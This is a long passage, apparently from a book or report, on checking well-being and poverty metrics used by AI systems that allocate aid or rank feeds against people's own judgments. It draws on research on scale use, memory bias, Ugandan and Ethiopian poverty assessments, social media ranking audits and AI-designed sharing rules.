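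*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, a 2021 paper by Mark Fabian, describes a survey in which people draw a line graph of their satisfaction over the past ten years. Putting all ten years on one scale can avoid the problem of people's scales changing over time, but the answers still depend on how well people remember those years.

### Mood, endings and forecasts

A passing mood can influence either kind of answer. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and found that they were more satisfied with their lives when it was sunny. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by mentioning the weather, presumably because people then discounted its effect. The weather effect has not held up well, and Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found almost no sign of it among more than a million Americans.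 Kaiser and Prati asked people directly whether they were having a good or bad day. The answers had a correlation of 0.17 with life-satisfaction ratings in one study and 0.24 in another. The correlations with direct comparisons to an earlier date were lower, at 0.12 and 0.19, so comparisons seem somewhat less affected by mood.

People can compare experiences inaccurately because memory can discard how long something lasted. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation, the peak-end rule, is that people remember an episode by its most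 intense moment and its last one.

This result is a problem for Mill's test, since the volunteers had felt both pains within the hour. The longer trial left a better memory, which is some defence of their choice, but the benefit to memory from half a minute of cold water is very small. The same error could make a welfare programme look better than it was. If participants compare two training courses on the last day, they may prefer one with six miserable months and a pleasant final week to one that was tolerable throughout. Asking them during the courses as well would reveal this.

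Memory is not always as bad as this experiment suggests. In *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, Anvari, Moeck and colleagues dispute researchers' long-held assumption that people generally remember their feelings as stronger than they were.

Comparisons between options often require a forecast as well, and people forecast their feelings poorly. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied American students whose university assigned them at random to more or less desirable dormitories. Beforehand, the students expected the assignment to make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but it made very little. They had given too much weight to the large differences between the buildings and not enough to the company, which was good in nearly every dormitory.

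People make similar errors over ordinary years. In German panel data, *Well-being Changes from Year to Year* (Klemm, 2022) found that people on average remembered their satisfaction as having risen and expected it to rise further, while their actual ratings fell slightly. Easterlin argues that people are optimistic partly because they judge a higher future income by their present aspirations, which will have risen by the time the money arrives. A designer who asks villagers to choose between two untried programmes is relying on such forecasts, which is another reason to let them try both.

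### Correcting for strict and generous graders

An AI system that allocates aid has to compare different people, as well as one person's present with her past. Nobody has lived two people's lives, so researchers ask everyone to rate the same third thing.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes to compare ratings from people who use the same scale differently. A vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, such as Maria, who is 40 and has a dull but steady job, two healthy children and a bad back. Suppose two respondents both rate their own lives 6, but the first gives Maria a 7 and the second gives her a 5. The first thinks her own life is worse than Maria's, and the second thinks his is better. If they picture the same Maria, the second respondent is better off than the first, despite their identical ratings.

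Angus Deaton objected that people differ in how much they sympathise with an imaginary person such as Maria, and that they may fill in the missing details from their own lives. A respondent in a slum may imagine that Maria has a leaking roof, while one in a suburb may imagine that she has a garden. Their ratings would then differ because they pictured different lives, not because they used the scale differently. The method also assumes that people rate themselves as strictly as they rate strangers.

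Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to avoid these problems by adding questions unrelated to anybody's life. They recruited 3,358 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents rated their well-being on sliders from 0 to 100, then used the same sliders for 18 calibration questions, each of which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some were vignettes, but others asked, for example, how dark a grey circle was. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives highly, and people who spread their answers widely on one set did so on the other. Since a circle is equally dark for everyone, part of the variation in well-being ratings must come from how people use sliders.

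One person's answers to the calibration questions were close to a straight-line function of another's. Two numbers can therefore describe how someone uses the scale, a shift and a stretch:

rating = shift + stretch × (rating on the average person's scale)

In this invented example, two people rate a pale circle, a dark circle and their own lives:

| | Pale circle | Dark circle | Own life | Own life, corrected |
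|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent | 30 | 80 | – | – |
| Ana | 40 | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| Ben | 20 | 90 | 69 | 65 |

Ana's answers are 30 points apart where the average respondent's are 50 apart, so her stretch is 30/50 = 0.6. Her shift is 40 − 0.6 × 30 = 22. Her life rating of 64 becomes (64 − 22)/0.6 = 70 on the average person's scale. Ben uses more of the scale than most people, with a stretch of 1.4 and a shift of −22, so his 69 becomes 65. After the correction, Ana seems to have the better life, although her original rating was lower than Ben's.

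The correction is unreliable for individuals. If Ana had accidentally rated the dark circle 65 instead of 70, her corrected life rating would have been 78. Benjamin and colleagues found that adjusting one person's score using a few calibration questions gives noisy and biased results, so they adjust averages and other statistics for groups. An assistant should not use this method to decide which of two users is worse off.

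In comparisons between groups, adjusting for differences in scale use barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the corresponding results for anxiety. This is because people use the scale more similarly around the typical life-satisfaction rating than around the typical anxiety rating. The largest effect was on inequality. Once the researchers removed random errors and differences in scale use, the variance of people's well-being fell by more than half, so a government relying on the raw ratings would greatly overestimate how unequal its citizens' lives are.

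The researchers tested the method on ratings of things with known answers. People's ratings of their own height on the 0 to 100 slider matched their height in ordinary units more closely after the correction.

Calibration questions could also help distinguish bad memory from a change in how people use the scale, if the same people answered them every year. People's shifts are not very stable. Over about seven weeks, only half of the differences between people in their shifts persisted, compared with nearly 90% of the differences in their stretches. But questions about grey circles could miss the most important kind of change, because only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all questions. The rest is specific to what people are rating. If a country grows rich and people raise their idea of the best possible life, they have no reason to rate circles differently. Detecting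 that change would require vignettes about lives, which have all the problems Deaton raises. Benjamin and colleagues accept this trade-off between a cleaner measure of scale use and a more relevant one.

### The best and worst times of one's own life

Another approach lets people define their own scale. Jan Bernheim devised the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment in 1983 for people with cancer ("anamnestic" means based on recalling one's own history). According to *Subjective wellbeing and psychological symptoms of university students during the COVID-19 pandemic*, ordinary ratings had responded too little to changes in patients' condition, probably because sick people compared themselves with other sick people. Bernheim asked patients to score the best period of their lives as +5 and the worst as −5, then place the previous two weeks between them.

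*Comparing the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA) to a Conventional Happiness Question* (Verhofstadt, Bleys and Van Ootegem, 2019) reports a 2014 survey in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, that used both this scale and an ordinary happiness question, each running from −5 to +5. The average was 1.80 on the self-anchored scale and 2.30 on the ordinary one, and the correlation between them was 0.59. Thinking back to the best period of their lives apparently made people rate the present lower. The best periods had lasted three and a half years on average and mostly fell between the ages of 18 and 30. About two-thirds of people gave family as a reason for them, and nearly as many gave relationships. Poor health was the most common reason for the worst periods, at 35%.

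Verhofstadt and colleagues go too far when they conclude, from the similar things people named in Germany and South Africa, that the two ends of the scale are universal. Two people may both name health as the reason for their worst period when one had a broken leg and the other had leukaemia, and a −5 does not mean the same for both. Personality traits also still mattered in the Flemish data, though researchers had hoped the method would filter out their influence.

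It works better for following one person over time, as long as the two ends stay the same. Suppose we could score a woman's life from 0 to 100, and her worst period was a 40, her best a 90 and her present life a 65. Her present life is halfway between the two ends, so she answers 0. Then her husband dies, and for a year her life is a 15. When it returns to 65, she is two-thirds of the way from her new worst period to her best, so she answers +1.7. Her life is as good as it was before, but her rating has risen because she has known something worse. Researchers can avoid this by using her original two periods in every later interview.

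Sen's objection applies fully to this scale. A woman who has been hungry all her life can only choose a less hungry year as her best period. If the current year is just as good, she will answer +5, the same as a rich woman in the happiest year of her life.

### How people arrive at a number

All these corrections treat the rating as a feeling converted into a number by some rule. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet describe a respondent who must decide which parts of her life to consider, compare her life with others she might have led, and then convert that judgment into a number. Even the first step relies on recollection. Prati, quoted in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *Research reveals ‘deep asymmetry’ in life satisfaction recall* (2022), calls answering the life-satisfaction question "an act of memory". If he is right, ratings are an imperfect standard for judging people's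 memories.

Fabian and colleagues interviewed 100 people in the UK and asked them to explain how they chose their numbers. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports that the interviews broadly confirmed earlier evidence that the question measures what it should, but that answers also regularly departed from the assumptions behind averages. Respondents rarely described the steps on their scale as equal. Major shocks seemed to change what the numbers meant to them, which fits Kaiser's finding about unemployment and widowhood. This is some evidence that people's use of the scale really changes, but it is not decisive, because their explanations of how they chose a number may be as unreliable as their memories.

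The finding about unequal steps is compatible with Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey evidence, though it sounds worse than their result that people's spacing was on average only mildly uneven. Most people's steps can be uneven enough for them to say so when an interviewer presses them, but not uneven enough to reverse many results.

Many of those interviewed also never used the top of the scale. Someone who thinks a 10 is unattainable may never rate her life above an 8 or a 9. Once she has given that rating, further improvements will not raise it, though she might still say, correctly, that life is better than last year. This could explain some of the improvements that satisfied people in the British panel reported but that did not show in their ratings. It cannot explain most of them, because Prati and Senik found the same pattern in the middle of the scale, where people had room to give a higher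 number.

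## When local judgments and household surveys disagree

One person may misremember whether her life has improved, but the same answer from dozens of communities is harder to dismiss. *Poverty Knowledge and Policy Processes* describes a conference in Kampala, Uganda, in late 1999 at which a World Bank adviser cited household surveys and said that poverty was falling steadily. A team that had visited poor communities reported there that poverty was increasing.

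### Two accounts of poverty in Uganda

Uganda's statisticians surveyed household consumption six times between 1992 and 2000, counting the food that families grew as well as what they bought. The poverty line was the cost of enough calories, on the typical diet of the poorer half of the population, plus an allowance for other needs. Appleton and Booth (2001), in *Combining Participatory and Survey-based Approaches to Poverty Monitoring and Analysis*, give the share of people below it:

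| | 1992–93 | 1993–94 | 1994–95 | 1995–96 | 1997–98 | 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 55.7% | 51.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 44.4% | 35.2% |
| Rural | 59.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 48.7% | 39.1% |
| Urban | 27.8% | 21.0% | 21.5% | 19.8% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

The communities' account comes from a participatory poverty assessment in 1998–99. Researchers from nine Ugandan organisations spent eight months holding discussions and ranking exercises in 24 rural and 12 urban communities. According to an early summary, people in all 36 communities saw the poor "as getting poorer and the rich as getting richer".

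The final report, published in 2000, no longer made this claim in its section on trends and said instead that people remembered the 1990s as better than the 1980s. Appleton and Booth think the survey results probably influenced the change. Both teams answered to the finance ministry, which would not have wanted to publish a flat contradiction. The report therefore dropped the communities' judgment before anyone had properly tested it.

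The survey figures also mattered politically. In early 2001, during the run-up to a presidential election, the adviser released preliminary results, and days later the main national newspaper celebrated the fall in poverty. *Poverty Knowledge and Policy Processes* quotes a technical assistant who did not believe the figures at first as saying "we've repeated them so many times, we've started to believe them".

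The fall in measured poverty still looks real. Households that took part in both the 1992–93 and 1999–2000 surveys showed nearly the same growth in consumption as the full samples. The national accounts, which rely largely on production figures, gave about the same growth rate, 5.3% a year per person. Consumption rose at every level, from the poorest households to the richest, so poverty fell wherever one draws the poverty line. Appleton calculated the poverty figures himself, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but these are good checks.

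Much of the disagreement arose because the communities were talking about different years from the surveys. They often compared the present with the time before Idi Amin seized power in 1971, and one group went back to 1915. People in one community in Moyo, in the north, said food was much more plentiful in the 1990s than in the 1980s, but still scarcer than in the early 1970s. They could truthfully have said that life had improved or that it had got worse, depending on the starting date.

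The communities were not typical of Uganda either. According to Woodhouse's *Local Identities of Poverty*, the organisers chose seven of the nine districts because they were among the poorest. The last survey left out four districts because of insecurity. The north was also doing badly, which could not be seen in national averages. Angemi (2012), in *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Data to Improve Our Understanding of Poverty*, used a panel of 1,309 households to estimate which were vulnerable, meaning likely to be poor in the next period. Nationally, the vulnerable share of the population fell from 57% to 25% between 1992–93 and 1999–2000. But in the north, 90% of vulnerable households stayed vulnerable, and 48% of the others became so.

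People may also have meant something different by "poorer". The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.364 to 0.384 over the same years. Someone who judges poverty by comparison with richer neighbours could say that the poor were falling further behind even though they were eating better.

Even where both sides meant the same years and places, consumption could have risen while lives got worse. Appleton and Booth went through the possible reasons, many of which came from earlier work by Kimberley McClean and Rosemary McGee:

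| Possible explanation | Evidence in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Prices rose faster than the official index | Food prices rose by 51% in the survey data and 52% in the index |
| Families bought food they used to grow, which inflated their spending | The poverty estimates already valued home-grown food at market prices |
| Harvests shrank | Survey data implied that yields had risen |
| Families sold assets to pay for consumption | No test, as the surveys asked little about assets |
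| The extra money went on medicine or alcohol | No test, though the surveys recorded such spending |
| Women got a smaller share of what the household consumed | No test |
| Health or safety declined | Child survival improved, but AIDS was harming adults and some districts became less safe |
| People's expectations rose | No test |

The national price figures agree, but this check is weaker than it looks because food prices in the same survey data rose by 62% in the rural west and by only 31% in eastern towns. A family in the rural west that spent 60% more on food would seem 5% better off if spending were adjusted for national food prices, but about 1% worse off if it were adjusted for local ones. One of the complaints about prices came from a poor community in Bushenyi, a western district. Valuing home-grown food correctly also doesn't account for firewood that people once gathered for free,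 or for new toilet charges in Kampala. When a family starts paying for these things, the survey records higher consumption even though the family is no better off.

Even in the surveys, several simple indicators of welfare got worse between the 1995–96 and 1997–98 rounds, while consumption rose. The next round could not show whether the decline had continued, because the statisticians had revised the questions in response to the participatory assessment.

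McGee (2004), in *Constructing Poverty Trends in Uganda*, concludes that the local judgments and the household surveys are compatible when explored carefully. They are if the communities were describing a longer period, poorer places or more than consumption. But the claim that poor Ugandans in general were consuming less than in 1992 would still be wrong, because consumption among the poorest 40% of rural households had risen by more than a third.

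A second participatory assessment covered 60 communities and focused mainly on 1990 to 2002. *Deepening the Understanding of Poverty* (2002), by Uganda's Ministry of Finance, Planning and Economic Development, reports no clear trend. People said schools, clinics and safe water had become much easier to reach, but in nine of the 12 districts they said farming, livestock or fishing was doing badly. Displaced people in Kitgum, one of the districts missing from the survey figures, had lost their land and depended on relief food.

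*Right Target, Wrong Mechanism* (Bahiigwa, Rigby and Woodhouse, 2005) reports that surveys also showed rural poverty rising between 2000 and 2003. Most rural households consumed less, while the richest tenth consumed 5% more. Farmers' complaints in 2002 agreed with these surveys from about the same time, but this does not prove the communities right about the 1990s.

### Ranking the households in one village

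Researchers can avoid most of the confusion that arose in Uganda by asking villagers to rank particular households at the time of the survey. In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Vivi Alatas and colleagues tested this approach in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages, officials predicted consumption with a proxy means test. In others, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. The researchers compared the resulting lists of poor households with a consumption survey, using a poverty line of $2 a day. The test misclassified about 30% of households and the meetings about 33%.

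Villagers were nevertheless more satisfied with the lists the meetings produced. Favouritism by local leaders did not explain the meetings' extra errors. In some villages, chosen at random, only leaders attended, and their lists were no worse. Alatas and colleagues concluded that the villagers' concept of poverty differed from the one used in the survey.

The villagers' satisfaction is some evidence for their concept, but people may also like a list because they helped make it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing both lists to residents who missed the meeting, without saying who made each one.

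Ethiopian villagers agreed with the survey much less. Ranucci, Abay and Tiberti (2025), in *Perceived Need and Measured Well-Being*, analysed 2,614 households, in villages where the survey covered about 20 each. Every household ranked all those on its village's list, itself included, from the neediest to the least needy. Six community leaders, such as an elder, a teacher and a women's representative, also agreed on a single ranking. These are the correlations with rankings based on the survey:

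| Who did the ranking | Household's total spending | Spending per person | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household itself | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Its peers | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Community leaders | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| All three combined | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Even the leaders' 0.32 is low. At that level, the leaders and the survey would agree on which of two households spends more in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. All the rankings matched assets better than spending, probably because neighbours can see a tin roof or a cow more easily than a week's meals.

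The researchers combined the rankings by multiplying each household's three positions and sorting the households by the result. This helped with assets but hardly at all with total spending. Another version gave more weight, for each household, to whichever ranking came closest to the survey, and reached correlations of up to 0.63. That figure is a poor guide to how the method would work in practice, because calculating the weights requires the survey data that the rankings are supposed to replace.

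Leaders were more accurate in towns than in the countryside, and both neighbours and leaders were more accurate where there had been fighting or drought, perhaps because hardship was easier to see. The rankings matched the survey poorly among herding communities, where custom favours sharing outside aid.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2025) compared community rankings in Bangladesh with a proxy means test and with machine learning on mobile phone records. The phone model is trained on surveyed households to predict consumption from phone use, then applied to everyone else. According to Ranucci and colleagues, the community rankings agreed only weakly with the survey, though they did better in rural areas. The phone model and the proxy means test were both more cost-effective than the community rankings.

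This comparison favours the algorithm because its designers trained it to predict consumption and then judged it on the same measure. Villagers who thought an isolated pensioner needed help more than a family with slightly less to spend would be marked wrong. The result is useful only to a government that has already decided to find the people who consume least.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

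Suppose a survey ranks a widow's household 15th poorest of 20, while her neighbours rank it third poorest. An AI system that pays the poorest five households will pay hers only if it uses the neighbours' ranking. Which ranking it should use depends on why the two differ.

When local judgments and a household survey disagree, Uganda's experience suggests first checking that both describe the same people at the same time. If a widow's son supported her for most of the year but left last month, the survey may be right about the year as a whole, and her neighbours may be right about how she is living now. Angemi notes that McGee recommended in 2000 that the surveys and the participatory assessments include some of the same households. Appleton and Booth thought matching the sites was impractical, and suggested asking people at the participatory sites some of the survey's questions instead.

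**A different idea of welfare.** The neighbours may know what the widow spends but care more that she has nobody to turn to. Researchers can ask them to rank the households again by spending alone. If she moves from third place to 14th, the neighbours knew what she spends and were applying another standard. The system should then follow their original ranking over the metric, because the metric omits something that the affected people count as part of a good life. But it should not copy a ranking based on something unrelated to how well people live, such as one that puts a family last because of its religion.

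The survey may be wrong about the widow. She may have paid for a funeral in the month when the interviewer called, which would make her look rich. A second visit would reveal this, and a look at her possessions might too. If so, researchers should correct her recorded spending, but consumption may still be the right thing to measure.

The Ethiopian data allow a rough estimate of how much such errors matter. Households' total spending in 2019 and 2023 had a correlation of 0.31. If the errors in the two years were unrelated and equally large, at least 31% of the variation in either year must reflect real differences in spending between households. A perfect ranking by spending would then have a correlation of at least √0.31, or 0.56, with the survey. The leaders' rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, so survey error is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement. This reasoning fails if the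 same households misreport in the same way every time, because the survey would then look more reliable than it is.

**Strategic answers and favouritism.** When money is at stake, neighbours may exaggerate the widow's need because they like her or she has promised them a share. In Ethiopia, where the question was about need for assistance, the average household ranked itself about sixth from the bottom, while its peers and the leaders ranked it between eighth and ninth. Leaders in towns ranked their own relatives about two places needier than the relatives' spending implied. This looks like favouritism, but relatives also know about hardships that families hide. Asking close friends outside the family would help distinguish the two explanations.

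A stronger test is to vary the stakes at random. In the Ethiopian study, leaders in some villages were given real money to distribute, while leaders elsewhere were told to imagine it. Once the analysis allowed for other differences between households and villages, real money had no clear effect on how well the leaders' rankings matched the survey. If a test finds such an effect, the survey should take precedence over the judgments of people who stand to gain, but there is no reason to discard everyone else's.

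Neighbours cannot rank a household accurately if they don't know it. In the Ethiopian villages, peers did not know the household they were ranking in about a fifth of cases, compared with under 3% for the leaders. Peers tended to rank unknown households as less needy than the survey did, so a newcomer could lose aid for being new. The system could ask each person how well they know a household and ignore rankings by strangers.

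Large families are a more difficult case. Rural Ethiopians ranked them as better off than their spending per person implied. The rankers may have forgotten how many children these families had to feed, or they may have thought that more workers made a family more secure. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the rankers how many people live in each household. If that half ranks large families lower than the other half does, the other half lacked information, and the spending data should be preferred to their judgment. If both halves rank them the same, dividing spending equally by the number of people may be the wrong way to measure welfare.

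**Adaptation.** A woman who has been hungry for years may rank herself in the middle of the village because she no longer expects enough to eat. Her neighbours may agree if they are hungry too. As with Sen's cases of unreported illness, the best evidence comes from a check that does not depend on expectations, such as weighing her. The result should override her judgment about whether she is underfed, but not necessarily her preference between food parcels and a pension.

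In the Ethiopian study, households whose spending had fallen since 2019 placed themselves, on average, 5.2 positions from where the survey put them, compared with 6.3 for the others. Most people ranked themselves too near the bottom, so those who had fallen were bound to look more accurate. Their smaller error is therefore weak evidence against adaptation, even though one might expect a larger error if people had quickly got used to being poorer.

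Expectations can also rise, which may have happened in Uganda. Appleton and Booth suggest asking the same people about their past and present material conditions and whether they think poverty has increased. Someone who ate once a day in 1992 and eats three times a day now has not become poorer in food, even if she says poverty has increased. But if she is also afraid of being robbed, or cannot pay for secondary school, her complaint still reflects a problem that a consumption survey leaves out.

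A system that has to pay people next month cannot wait for all these tests. If the survey and the neighbours' judgments give two lists of the five poorest households out of 20, and two households are on both lists, the system could pay all eight. With the same budget, each would receive five-eighths of the planned amount. The two households on both lists would get much less than planned, but nobody on either list would be left out.

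## AI objectives that have been tested against people's choices

Researchers have also checked the metrics of algorithms that already decide what people see or receive, and have studied social media most closely. A company cannot observe what a post is worth to a reader, so its ranking algorithm usually treats engagement as evidence of what she wants, and predicts whether she will like the post, reply to it or linger over it.

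### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this assumption in February 2023 with 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

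Readers scored the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and by convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.) They scored its political tweets 0.18 lower than the newest political tweets and judged them much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm therefore does clearly better on engagement, but only slightly better in people's answers overall, and worse in their answers about political tweets.

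Milli and colleagues then selected the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly 20 that person had judged. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the people attacked had no say in the selection.

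Readers had only three possible answers to choose from, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other political side, attacks on that side became much rarer, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The tweets selected this way scored no worse on readers' own answers.

Participants had read tweets from both original feeds, but one at a time and mixed together, so they never compared the two feeds. Nobody used the third feed. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

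In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest why the posts people engage with differ from the ones they want to see. In autumn 2024, they compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote values that people ranked lower (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

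People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, apparently because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a reader who argues with a post may get more posts like it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it experimentally, and the evidence on individual behaviour comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Stated values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read, since someone who values kindness may still want news about cruelty. The team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, though Epstein told Stanford University (2026) that it could do little more than echo people's tastes.

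### Feeds that people have tried

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared whole feeds. The researchers interviewed some participants about what they wanted to see and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Other participants wrote out their wishes by hand in a structured format. They preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. A system designed to give people what they want may therefore fail because it collects their wishes badly, even if those wishes would make a good objective.

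In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their rankings overlapped less with the engagement ranking than random rankings did. They said they wanted diverse perspectives, but their feeds contained about as much content from across the political divide as before, whereas users' choices in the Twitter audit reduced it.

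A choice people make in an afternoon may change after weeks of use. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a longer test, led by William Brady, with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, participants used one of three randomly assigned feeds: one ranked by engagement, one showing the newest posts first, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more political content and moral outrage than the newest-first feed. People using the less toxic feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those using the engagement feed.

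Brady's participants knew their feed well, but each had only one, so the result compares ratings from two groups that saw different feeds. Participants could have chosen between the feeds if everyone had tried both, in varying order. The researchers also surveyed only users, although outraged posts may harm people who never open the app, such as a refugee whose neighbours read those posts.

Another problem with long trials is that people drop out. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. They delayed every feed by half a second so that slow loading would not put people off the new rankings. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week. If people who disliked a new ranking left first, the opinions of those who stayed would make it look better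 than it was. Comparing the dropout rate for each new ranking with the rate for the unchanged feed would help show whether people were rejecting the ranking or just the extension.

Companies can also train a ranking on satisfaction directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day trial on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic, in which a model trained on questionnaires raised both reported satisfaction and watch time. Seven days is too short to show the sustained value to users that the paper claims, and a model trained on questionnaire answers should do well on questionnaires. It would be better to ask people a month later whether they want the old ranking back.

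The wording of a comparison also affects what it measures. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) showed 141 people pairs of feeds, one ranked by a value they held and one by engagement, and asked which contained more content reflecting that value. The answers can show whether the ranking worked as intended, but not whether anyone would rather use it.

### Voting on how to share money

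An earlier experiment came closer to Mill's test, because people experienced two rules before choosing between them, though only in a game. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played in groups of four for real money. In each of ten rounds, players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. One player received ten coins a round, and the other three each received ten or fewer.

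Suppose the rich player contributes 4 of her 10 coins, and three poorer players each contribute both of their 2. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16, which three standard rules would divide like this:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1.9 | 4.7 |

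If the pool is divided equally, each player gets back only 0.4 of every coin she contributes, so everyone has a reason to keep her coins. Dividing the pool by the number of coins each player contributed removes that incentive but preserves the rich player's advantage. Dividing it by the fraction of her own coins each player contributed rewards the poorer players' effort but gives the rich player little reason to contribute.

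To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then trained an AI, by trial and error, to design the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the AI's rule on new people, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for more money.

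The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares (513 of 776), 61% against payment in proportion to the coins each player contributed (450 of 740) and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed (951 of 1,744). In the most unequal games, it won only 47% against the last rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63% preferred the AI's rule to the trained players' divisions.

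That rule paid people mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Everyone it affected had tried it and had a vote, which almost never happens with real policies.

A second AI, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own income, designed a rule that favoured the three poorer players at the rich one's expense, as a system that maximises votes might be expected to do. In the unequal games, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. Overall, 57% of 736 people preferred the first AI's rule. The rich player was protected because she could withhold her coins. People too ill to work would have nothing to withhold, and the first AI's rule would pay them almost nothing. No player was in that position, so we cannot tell from the votes what such people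 would have thought of the rule.

Several of the same researchers later trained an AI to maximise players' total return in a related game (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2024). They then studied what the AI did and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain. The simpler rule produced a similar total return but was more popular with players, so total return must have left out something they cared about, perhaps being able to understand the rule.

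Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review this work alongside attempts to design auctions and taxes with AI. They caution that the quality of results from simulated economies depends on how well the simulated people match real ones. Researchers can have real voters judge a game's finished rule within the hour, but a country can't easily try two tax systems before choosing one.

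### The values implied by a Mexican cash programme

Researchers can work out what values an existing policy implies and ask people whether they share them when nobody can try both options. PROGRESA, a cash programme that Mexico began in 1997, ranked households in poor villages by a score based on factors such as income, housing and family structure. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) asked whether some families ranked above others because they would gain more or because the policy favoured them.

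Their method treats the value of paying a household as

w × (b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × change in child sickness + b₃ × change in missed schooling + a)

Here w is the weight on that kind of household, the b's are the weights on outcomes, and a is the value of paying a household regardless of the effects. Mexico had randomly chosen which of 506 villages joined the programme first, so the researchers could estimate how much different families gained. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the ranking of 7,767 households.

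Suppose a grant would add 20 units to an indigenous family's consumption and 10 to another family's. A policy that puts the indigenous family first may still value a unit of consumption equally for both. It may even give the indigenous family a weight of 0.8 and the other family a weight of 1, since 0.8 × 20 is more than 10. Similarly, PROGRESA's score ranked indigenous households much higher, but they gained so much more that their implied weight was slightly lower than other households'.

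Mexico changed the score in 2003, and in 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents about which households should have priority. These are the weights on a logarithmic scale, where a positive number means that a gain to such a household counts for more:

| | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Higher income (per unit of log income) | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
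| Each extra household member | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

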